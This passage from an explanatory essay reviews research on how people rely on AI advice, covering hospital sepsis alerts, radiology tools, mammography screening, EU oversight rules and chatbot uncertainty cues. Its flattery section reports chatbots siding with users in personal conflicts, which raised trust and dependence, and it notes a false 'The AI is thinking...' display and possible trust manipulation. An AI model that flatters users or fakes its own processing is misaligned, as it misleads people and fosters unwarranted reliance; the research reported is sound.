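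*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors sometimes met the nurses with indifference or suspicion. Doctors would ask the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said.

The warnings also upset the usual hospital hierarchy, in which doctors direct nurses. A nurse from another unit was telling a doctor that one of the doctor's own patients needed attention. PS News (2023) describes this challenge as one of the main problems researchers documented in a two-year study of the system.

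The nurses dealt with it by using their knowledge of the hospital and the people in it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a conversation with Sarro and the programme's manager, describes how the nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. They also developed new ways of working that made the warnings easier to accept. *Repairing Innovation*, a Data & Society report by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, calls this "repair work" and finds that nurses did most of it, often without recognition.

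Treatment seems to have improved. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, an average of 28% of patients received all the treatment steps specified by Medicare, the federal health insurer. In the next two quarters, 63% did.

We can't attribute all of that rise to the system. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 32,003 patients in a single group, so there was no comparison group without the system. The launch also brought extra attention from experienced nurses, who might have improved treatment even with a much cruder list of patients. And an average over nearly three years could hide a rise that had begun before the launch.

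The researchers observed doctors doubting the warnings and nurses trying to get doctors to consider them. The claim that the nurses' relationships kept the system in use is an interpretation of those observations, but a plausible one based on long contact with the hospital. For an early part of the work, Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. But she was not a complete outsider, since she also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with members of the Duke team.

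The case also can't show that good relationships outweigh a good explanation, because the nurses had no good explanation to give. It suggests that a hospital can sometimes get people to act on an AI system's warnings without a good explanation. A stronger test would send some warnings through the nurses and others straight to the doctors, give reasons for some of the warnings in each group, and record which ones the doctors acted on.

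### Three radiology departments

A large American teaching hospital provided a better comparison, because several of its departments used AI at the same time. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists there for more than 500 hours over ten months. The radiologists were diagnosing lung cancer, breast cancer and delays in children's bone development, and the researchers took notes on over 1,000 cases.

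All three departments used neural networks with good published results, and none of the tools gave reasons for its answers. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's answer. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed, but only the lung specialists regularly changed their minds because of the AI.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
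| Radiologists' doubt before seeing the AI's answer | High | High | Lower |
| Evidence they could re-examine | Detailed CT scans in many slices and views, often with earlier scans | Mammograms from several angles, earlier images and medical records | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight of these a day, among 40–50 other diagnoses |
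| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Investigated, and often changed their judgement | Glanced at the image and dismissed the AI's answer | Looked again and kept their own answer |

The lung tool circled each spot that might be a tumour. The radiologists zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. In one case the tool circled three spots that a radiologist had not reported. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. In effect, the radiologists worked out their own reasons for accepting or rejecting each circle. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation".

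The breast cancer tool also marked the exact spot, so a missing location can't explain why its users ignored it. They complained that it marked harmless scars and calcium deposits they had already considered. "I blow so many things off," one said. Like the fighter pilots who switched off warning systems because of nuisance alerts, they had seen too many marks that led to nothing. Another user, who had under three minutes per patient, said evaluating the tool's results was not worth her time.

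Radiologists didn't always feel free to use the tool's answer, even when it might have been useful. One explained that if a spot looked worrying but the tool had not marked it, "you couldn't use that information" to decide against a biopsy. On this view, an explanation of why the tool hadn't marked the spot couldn't have changed what happened to the patient.

The bone-age specialists had the least to investigate when the tool disagreed with them. One of them judged a boy's bones to be between eight and nine years old, while the tool put them close to ten. She said she would try to find out why, but she looked again at the same X-ray and book, found nothing new and kept her answer. The tool also gave ages in years and months, although the radiologists worked in whole years and didn't see how anyone could be more precise. In published tests, it had agreed with radiologists over 95% of the time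 on whether a child's bone age was normal, so many of these disagreements may not have affected the diagnosis.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether professionals investigate an AI's answer: whether it can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can examine. They offer these factors as possibilities for others to test. Three departments are too few to separate their effects, especially as the diseases, images and tools also differed. The lung tool may have made more useful suggestions than the breast tool, regardless of the published results.

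Without long-term results for the patients, the researchers also couldn't tell whether the breast specialists ignored good advice or saved time by ignoring bad advice. In one case, a colleague had called a patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and the next radiologist judged the spot benign from new images. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case without a confirmed outcome.

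Radiologists elsewhere still report similar trouble. In a 2025 RSNA article, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Were the explanations just bad?

A defender of explanations could object that this evidence comes from cases where explanations were poor or missing, so it doesn't show that good ones are weak. This is a strong objection. The three radiology tools gave no reasons, the Duke nurses had none to pass on, and Merlin's users didn't know how the app worked. The betting game offered only confidence scores, and the people who rated meal plans and prison sentences read only that an explanation was possible. Ventura and colleagues showed people an explanation of every prediction but never varied it.

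The bone-age department had a better option available. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the tool's algorithm could map the areas of the X-ray that mattered most to its answer, but the hospital had not installed this feature. During the study, two radiologists argued about whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which they considered a less reliable guide than the fingers. A map might have settled the argument quickly.

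Lebovitz and colleagues think that explanations "may enable but not guarantee" professionals' use of an AI's answers, because professionals still need the time and the will to study them. This is a prediction, not a finding, since nobody in the three departments had explanations for the AI's answers.

An experiment in two stages could test it. The researchers would first give the bone-age specialists the map and plenty of time, with a panel of experts to settle the correct age for each child. If the map didn't help them tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones even then, it would be a bad explanation, and the researchers should find a better one before going further. If it did help, they would switch it on for a random half of the cases during ordinary shifts. The possible results, with invented figures for how much the map improves accuracy, would look like this:

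| What is true | With plenty of time | On an ordinary shift |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is bad | 0 points | 0 points |
| The explanation is good, but circumstances outweigh it | 6 points | 0 points |
| The explanation is good enough to overcome the circumstances | 6 points | 6 points |

The researchers could also record whether the radiologists opened the map. If the radiologists rarely opened it on a busy shift, lack of time would be the likely obstacle. If they studied it, agreed with the tool and still reported their original answer, the researchers would need to ask what stopped them from changing it.

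The experiment might not give a clear answer, because the quality of an explanation partly depends on where people use it. A map that takes a minute to interpret could be excellent for someone who assesses eight hands a day and useless for someone with under three minutes per mammogram, so making it quicker to read would both improve the explanation and ease the time pressure. By contrast, a better explanation won't spare a patient a biopsy if the radiologist isn't free to cancel it based on the tool's answer.

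## What improves reliance when explanations do not?

When doctors follow a diagnostic program in the wrong cases, their hospital can explain the program better, but it can also change how they use it so that they judge its answers more carefully. Or it can change which cases go to the doctors and which to the program, so that less depends on the doctors' judgement of its advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

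A doctor who reads a program's diagnosis of pneumonia before she looks at a scan tends to look for pneumonia. If she has to record her own diagnosis first, she can compare it with the program's, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Psychologists call a rule like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Hospitals already use others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

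In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such rules with 199 people online. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. One rule made people answer before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

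| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The rules reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. In 100 meals, people would get about five more answers right when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right. The rules are still worth using if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

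The 48% is an average over all three rules, whose results did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment what answering first contributes by itself. Answering first probably doesn't fix underreliance. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed already made their own judgement before looking at the AI's answer, and those in two of the three departments still hardly ever changed their minds.

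Participants also found the system somewhat more complex with a forcing rule (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64), and those who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more from the rules. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else.

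In a hospital, the biggest drawback of requiring doctors to reach their own diagnosis before they see the program's may be the time it takes. They do all the work they would have done without the program, so it can't save them any time. The rule therefore makes more sense if the hospital bought the program to catch mistakes than if it bought it to shorten the queue.

### Learning how the cases turned out

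A doctor can learn when a program goes wrong only if she finds out which of its answers were wrong. With prompt feedback, she learns the correct diagnosis while she still remembers the case, and over time she may notice, for example, that the program often misses pneumonia behind the heart. Recording her own answer first helps, because otherwise she may persuade herself later that she had doubted the program all along.

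People seem to learn from results, as they did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems, told them the right answer after each one and asked how much they now trusted the AI. The trust people reported had a correlation of 0.43 with a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

Neither experiment included a group that never learned the results, so they can't show how much the feedback improved anyone's judgement. People also learn slowly from feedback when errors are rare. If a program is wrong 5% of the time and a doctor learns the true diagnosis for 40 patients a month, she will see about two errors a month. In a year, she might notice a common type of error but not an unusual one. She will probably also hear about some kinds of error less often than others, since a patient whom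 she and the program both wrongly clear may go to another hospital when he gets worse.

A hospital could avoid both problems by mixing the doctor's usual scans with old ones whose diagnoses have been confirmed, including many that the program had misread. Twenty old scans a week, at three minutes each, would take her an hour. The hospital would also need to tell her that the program errs more often on these scans than in her ordinary work, or she might start to distrust it too much.

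### Help that depends on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI system could respond to the trust that people reported. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Working alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time, and the simulated AI was right about 71% of the time. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

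The researchers tried to counter whichever mistake was more likely. If a user's trust fell below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its next answer. If it rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why that answer might be wrong. In between, users saw only the answer and a confidence score.

They tested the idea with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 60 people answering school science questions. Half of the people got the adapted help. The results below cover questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

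| | Ordinary help | Adapted help |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Doctors also made better decisions with adapted help from the simulated AI. But they became less accurate when it gave supporting reasons every time, which fits the earlier evidence that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. The researchers deliberately used this effect when people were too hard to persuade.

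The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks. The adapted help could itself change people's trust, so the moments of low trust may have differed somewhat between the groups. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each.

Adapted help takes time. When the AI gave supporting reasons, users had to wait 15 seconds before answering so that they would read them. A ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Pausing that long on each of 100 scans a day would take about 17 minutes. When trust was low, the researchers showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer, which made no real difference. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra thinking.

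The method's main weakness is that it responds to how much someone trusts the system, not to whether that trust is justified. A doctor who rates her trust at 9 in a program that is right 99% of the time is well calibrated, and a list of reasons to doubt it would probably make her decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the system's reliability. They also relied on people to report their trust after every problem, which few doctors would tolerate. None of their five ways of estimating trust from a user's history detected high or low trust well.

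A company that knew when customers doubted its product might also be tempted to offer persuasive reasons to trust it at those moments, whether or not the product deserved that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

Nobody knows whether these improvements would last through months of ordinary work. Buçinca and colleagues' participants answered 12 scored questions with each design, and Srinivasan and Thomason's answered 30. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Over time, a doctor might learn when to trust a program, but might also stop checking it or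 get tired of its alerts.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could tell these causes apart. Some doctors would use the program throughout, some would never use it, and others would start or stop at different times. If doctors in their tenth week of using the program did worse than doctors who started that week, habit would be the likely cause. If doctors who had just stopped using the program did worse than those who had never used it, they had probably lost some of their own skill.

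### Is the combination better than either alone?

All these methods assume that a person should see the AI's advice and then decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

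On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores on a test typically varied by ten points, that shortfall would be about two points. If a hospital has to leave a decision to a doctor, it therefore has good reason to give her an AI's advice, though it might do better still if it could let the AI decide.

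The average covers two opposite results. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, which was below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone.

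Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has no good way to tell when an AI has misjudged a review. This seems plausible, and it's a problem for anyone who wants a weaker human judge to supervise a stronger AI. They also found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

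These results don't rule out better ways of combining people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its output and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their combined result was a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss. The average for creative tasks was also slightly positive, though it could be due to chance. Most of the experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, and their results vary so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any particular job.

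### Sending a case to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a hospital should split its cases between radiologists and an AI or have both work on the same ones. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

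The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that there was no disease, and got worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by about 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they couldn't combine it well with the AI's estimate.

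Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the statistical model that best matched their behaviour, the weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, where 1 means taking the evidence at face value. Second, they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

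The second mistake can make an AI's help harmful. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above the 10% base rate, she takes it as further evidence of disease. With the weights above, she would raise her estimate to about 59%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her own. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, this mistake would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

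They then used the results to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate. The AI would decide most cases on which it was confident, and radiologists would decide many of the others, usually without seeing its estimate. The best split depends on the cost of missing a disease. If a miss costs less than $100 and a radiologist's reading costs $10, the AI should decide nearly every case. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should take part in only about 51% of cases. The split whose errors cost the least also saved about half of the radiologists' time.

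No hospital has tested this split. The calculation covers one type of abnormality at a time, while a radiologist looks for many things on the same X-ray. A radiologist who knew the AI had already removed the easy cases might also read the rest differently. And the specialists' combined opinion is only a substitute for the truth, since many chest diseases have no definitive test.

Training might eventually make it worthwhile for radiologists to work with the AI. If they correctly combined its evidence with their own, the best policy would assign many more cases to radiologists using the AI. About 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts who will benefit, but radiologists who are better at judging their own accuracy gain more. A hospital might therefore get more from giving radiologists feedback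 on their own readings than from another lesson about the AI.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A large Swedish trial tested a more cautious way of dividing the work. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists also saw the scores and, on the riskier examinations, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

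About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% went to two readers, every 100 women would need about 110 readings instead of 200. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or screening by the usual two readers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

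The percentages are cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell much less, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, and that fall could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any harm. Somewhat reassuringly, detection improved for invasive cancers, which can spread, and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

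The trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because it measured what happened to women in an ordinary screening programme. It can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from the AI's marks. But the sorting didn't require radiologists to accept any advice. The AI's score determined how many people read each mammogram, and a radiologist who thought the AI was useless would still have received the same examinations.

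The radiologists' trust still mattered once they started reading. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, and most women's scans had no second reader to catch a mistake. The programme as a whole did at least as well as the usual one, so any such effect can't have outweighed the benefits. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

Going further would mean removing one or both of the two radiologists from every reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another prospective trial, in which one radiologist and an AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than the usual method.

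### The duty to keep a person involved

The EU's AI Act limits how far a deployer can take people out of decisions. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

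These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a new regulation has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duty itself is unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

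The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match. EU data protection law is stricter about some decisions. For example, a company may not refuse someone credit by automated means alone, with certain exceptions. A bank might respond by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, but the law expects her involvement to be meaningful.

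Ben Green argues against relying on reviewers like her in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things they mostly can't do, according to the evidence, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He thinks such policies also make governments more comfortable using flawed algorithms and let them blame the employee when something goes wrong.

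Adding a human reviewer can create a trust problem in a process that had none. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 credit decisions, of which 950 are right. An employee who confirms them all changes no decisions, but customers may believe that someone has checked. If she instead takes the job seriously, corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones, she fixes 30 decisions and spoils 95. She has to judge the system's answers much better than that to do any good, and the bank now has to worry about her calibration as well as the system's accuracy.

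Green would require a government agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its form of human oversight works, and would give the public a chance to challenge this before the agency went ahead. This is sensible, and the agency could test the oversight with Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of the system alone, the person alone and the two together. The test should run long enough to catch a reviewer who starts out careful but is confirming everything by her tenth week.

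There is still a good case for keeping people involved. They may have information the system lacks, as the radiologists did when they read a patient's clinical history. They can notice when a system starts to fail in a way nobody planned for, and switch it off. Someone who has lost a loan or a university place can reasonably want an explanation from a person with the power to change the decision, even if that person makes mistakes too.

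A person doesn't need to review every case. Suppose the bank's employee looks only at appeals, and customers appeal against 40 of the 50 wrong decisions and 60 of the 950 right ones. With the same skill as before, she now fixes 24 decisions and spoils 6. Customers have already picked out most of the wrong decisions for her, because many know something about their finances that the system got wrong. Appeals won't catch every kind of error, though. A customer wrongly approved for a loan he can't repay is unlikely to complain until much later, so the bank would have to find those cases by checking a random sample.

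## How do chatbots and AI agents change the need for trust?

A bank employee who reviews one system's loan refusals all day can learn what it gets wrong. This is harder with a chatbot, because a person may ask it to correct a letter, explain a blood test and plan a holiday within ten minutes, and it may be much better at one of these tasks than at another. How confident the chatbot sounds may also not match how likely its answer is to be right, and its manner can lead people to trust it for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

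AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and may work for hours. Their users mostly decide what to let them do and when to check on them, rather than whether to accept each answer.

### One system, many tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for spotting faulty grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures, so these figures don't describe current chatbots. Each person did ten problems of each kind, with the tasks in random order. For each problem, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant, learned the right answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

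People carried their impressions from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next task was about three points higher. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier estimates out of the calculation. Some people being more optimistic throughout could explain the first finding, but it can't easily explain the second, because the order of the tasks was random.

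Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for users to reset their trust completely between tasks. This seems too strict for real chatbots, since a model that is good at one task is often good at others. A user who knows nothing about a chatbot's travel advice can reasonably take some encouragement from its grammar, but not much, and she can't tell from the screen how much is justified.

The participants also learned slowly within each task. To work out how far an estimate should move, the researchers treated a person's starting belief as if it rested on n₀ earlier observations. They inferred n₀ by asking what she would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. After result number t, her estimate m should change by

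(f − m)/(n₀ + t)

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose she starts at 70%, n₀ is 9, and the first answer is wrong. Her estimate should fall by 0.70/10, or seven points, to 63%. Participants moved about half as far as the formula required, which would leave her at about 66%.

They had unusually good conditions for learning because they found out the right answer every time. A chatbot user who switches tasks every few minutes may never see enough results to correct a bad first impression. Biswas and colleagues suggest displaying the system's reliability for each kind of task. That would work well for a grammar checker, but a chatbot's tasks don't divide neatly into kinds, and a single figure for "medical questions" would cover both the common cold and rare drug interactions.

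### Confidence in words

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate the model's confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. Its 122 participants read answers and explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

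People overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered multiple-choice questions, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers had picked many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard.

The table shows a more revealing measure, which is how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

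| Model | The model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a useful warning that their explanations mostly failed to pass on.

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Their confidence in the answers closely followed the wording and also rose with the length of the explanation, but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 with no explanation).

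Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling which answers were right. But this result was calculated from existing ratings, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence.

Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched subset. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues had found similar results with confidence scores for income predictions.

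How a chatbot words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began "I'm not sure, but…" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. An impersonal phrase about uncertainty had a weaker effect on how often people relied on wrong answers. So a developer could change how much people rely on a chatbot by changing a pronoun, without giving them new information.

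Hedging helps only if it is selective. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and hedges on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its hedged answers are wrong 31% of the time and its unhedged ones less than 3% of the time, so the user knows which answers most need checking. If the chatbot hedges on everything, or prints the same warning under every reply, its hedged answers are wrong 10% of the time, the same as its answers overall, and the hedges don't help her decide which ones to check.

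### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot's reply may contain a dozen claims, and a single hedge can't show which of them are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

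| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the cues significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, even though it was meant as a warning, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest look safe. A model's uncertainty about a word may also reflect only that several synonyms would fit, so the shading can mark a choice of wording rather than a doubtful fact.

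People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked answers less often. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also felt less sure of their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Accuracy stayed about the same, so checking less apparently did little harm, but that may be because checking didn't help much with such hard questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right.

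The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the versions also differed in their displays and in the source of their scores. The word scores were the model's probabilities, while the scores in the other two versions came from prompting the model to state its uncertainty. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and a display can't compensate for an inaccurate score.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also gives reason for caution about visual cues. Of the aids it compared, only highlighting uncertain text made people rate the language model significantly lower in every category than people who had no aid. On law school admission questions, it was also the only aid with which people's confidence in their decisions about relying on the model rose significantly more when those decisions were wrong than when they were right. Cues like this may make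 people less willing to take a model's advice, even when it is good.

Researchers have begun to study uncertainty cues outside exam questions. Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *More is not better*, studied visual uncertainty cues in decisions made with language models, on topics that Benk and Sokol describe as personal, legal, medical and scientific. An uncertainty score is easy to interpret for a drug dose, but it is much harder to say what "70% confident" would mean for advice to leave a marriage.

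### Flattery

A chatbot's agreeableness can also mislead people most when they ask for advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

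The experiments show that agreement by itself can raise trust. They don't show that the agreeable chatbot gave wrong answers more often, because nobody can say who was right in each of these quarrels. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust is unwarranted if it rises when a system becomes more flattering but no more capable. Long answers had a similar effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

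A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore reward agreement and length as well as accuracy, and misled users will be among the most satisfied.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them bear directly on trust. One, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The other, supporting human agency, means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. A third value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

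The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models deals with reliance more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, and not to flatter people or try to make them depend on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. Anthropic also compares healthy reliance on AI to relying on a good doctor or encyclopedia, which is sensible only if people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. This is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust.

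These are statements of intention, and a model may not behave as its developer intends. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version a solid document in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Hard cases matter here because being truthful about uncertainty can conflict with being useful, as when a worried user wants a plain answer.

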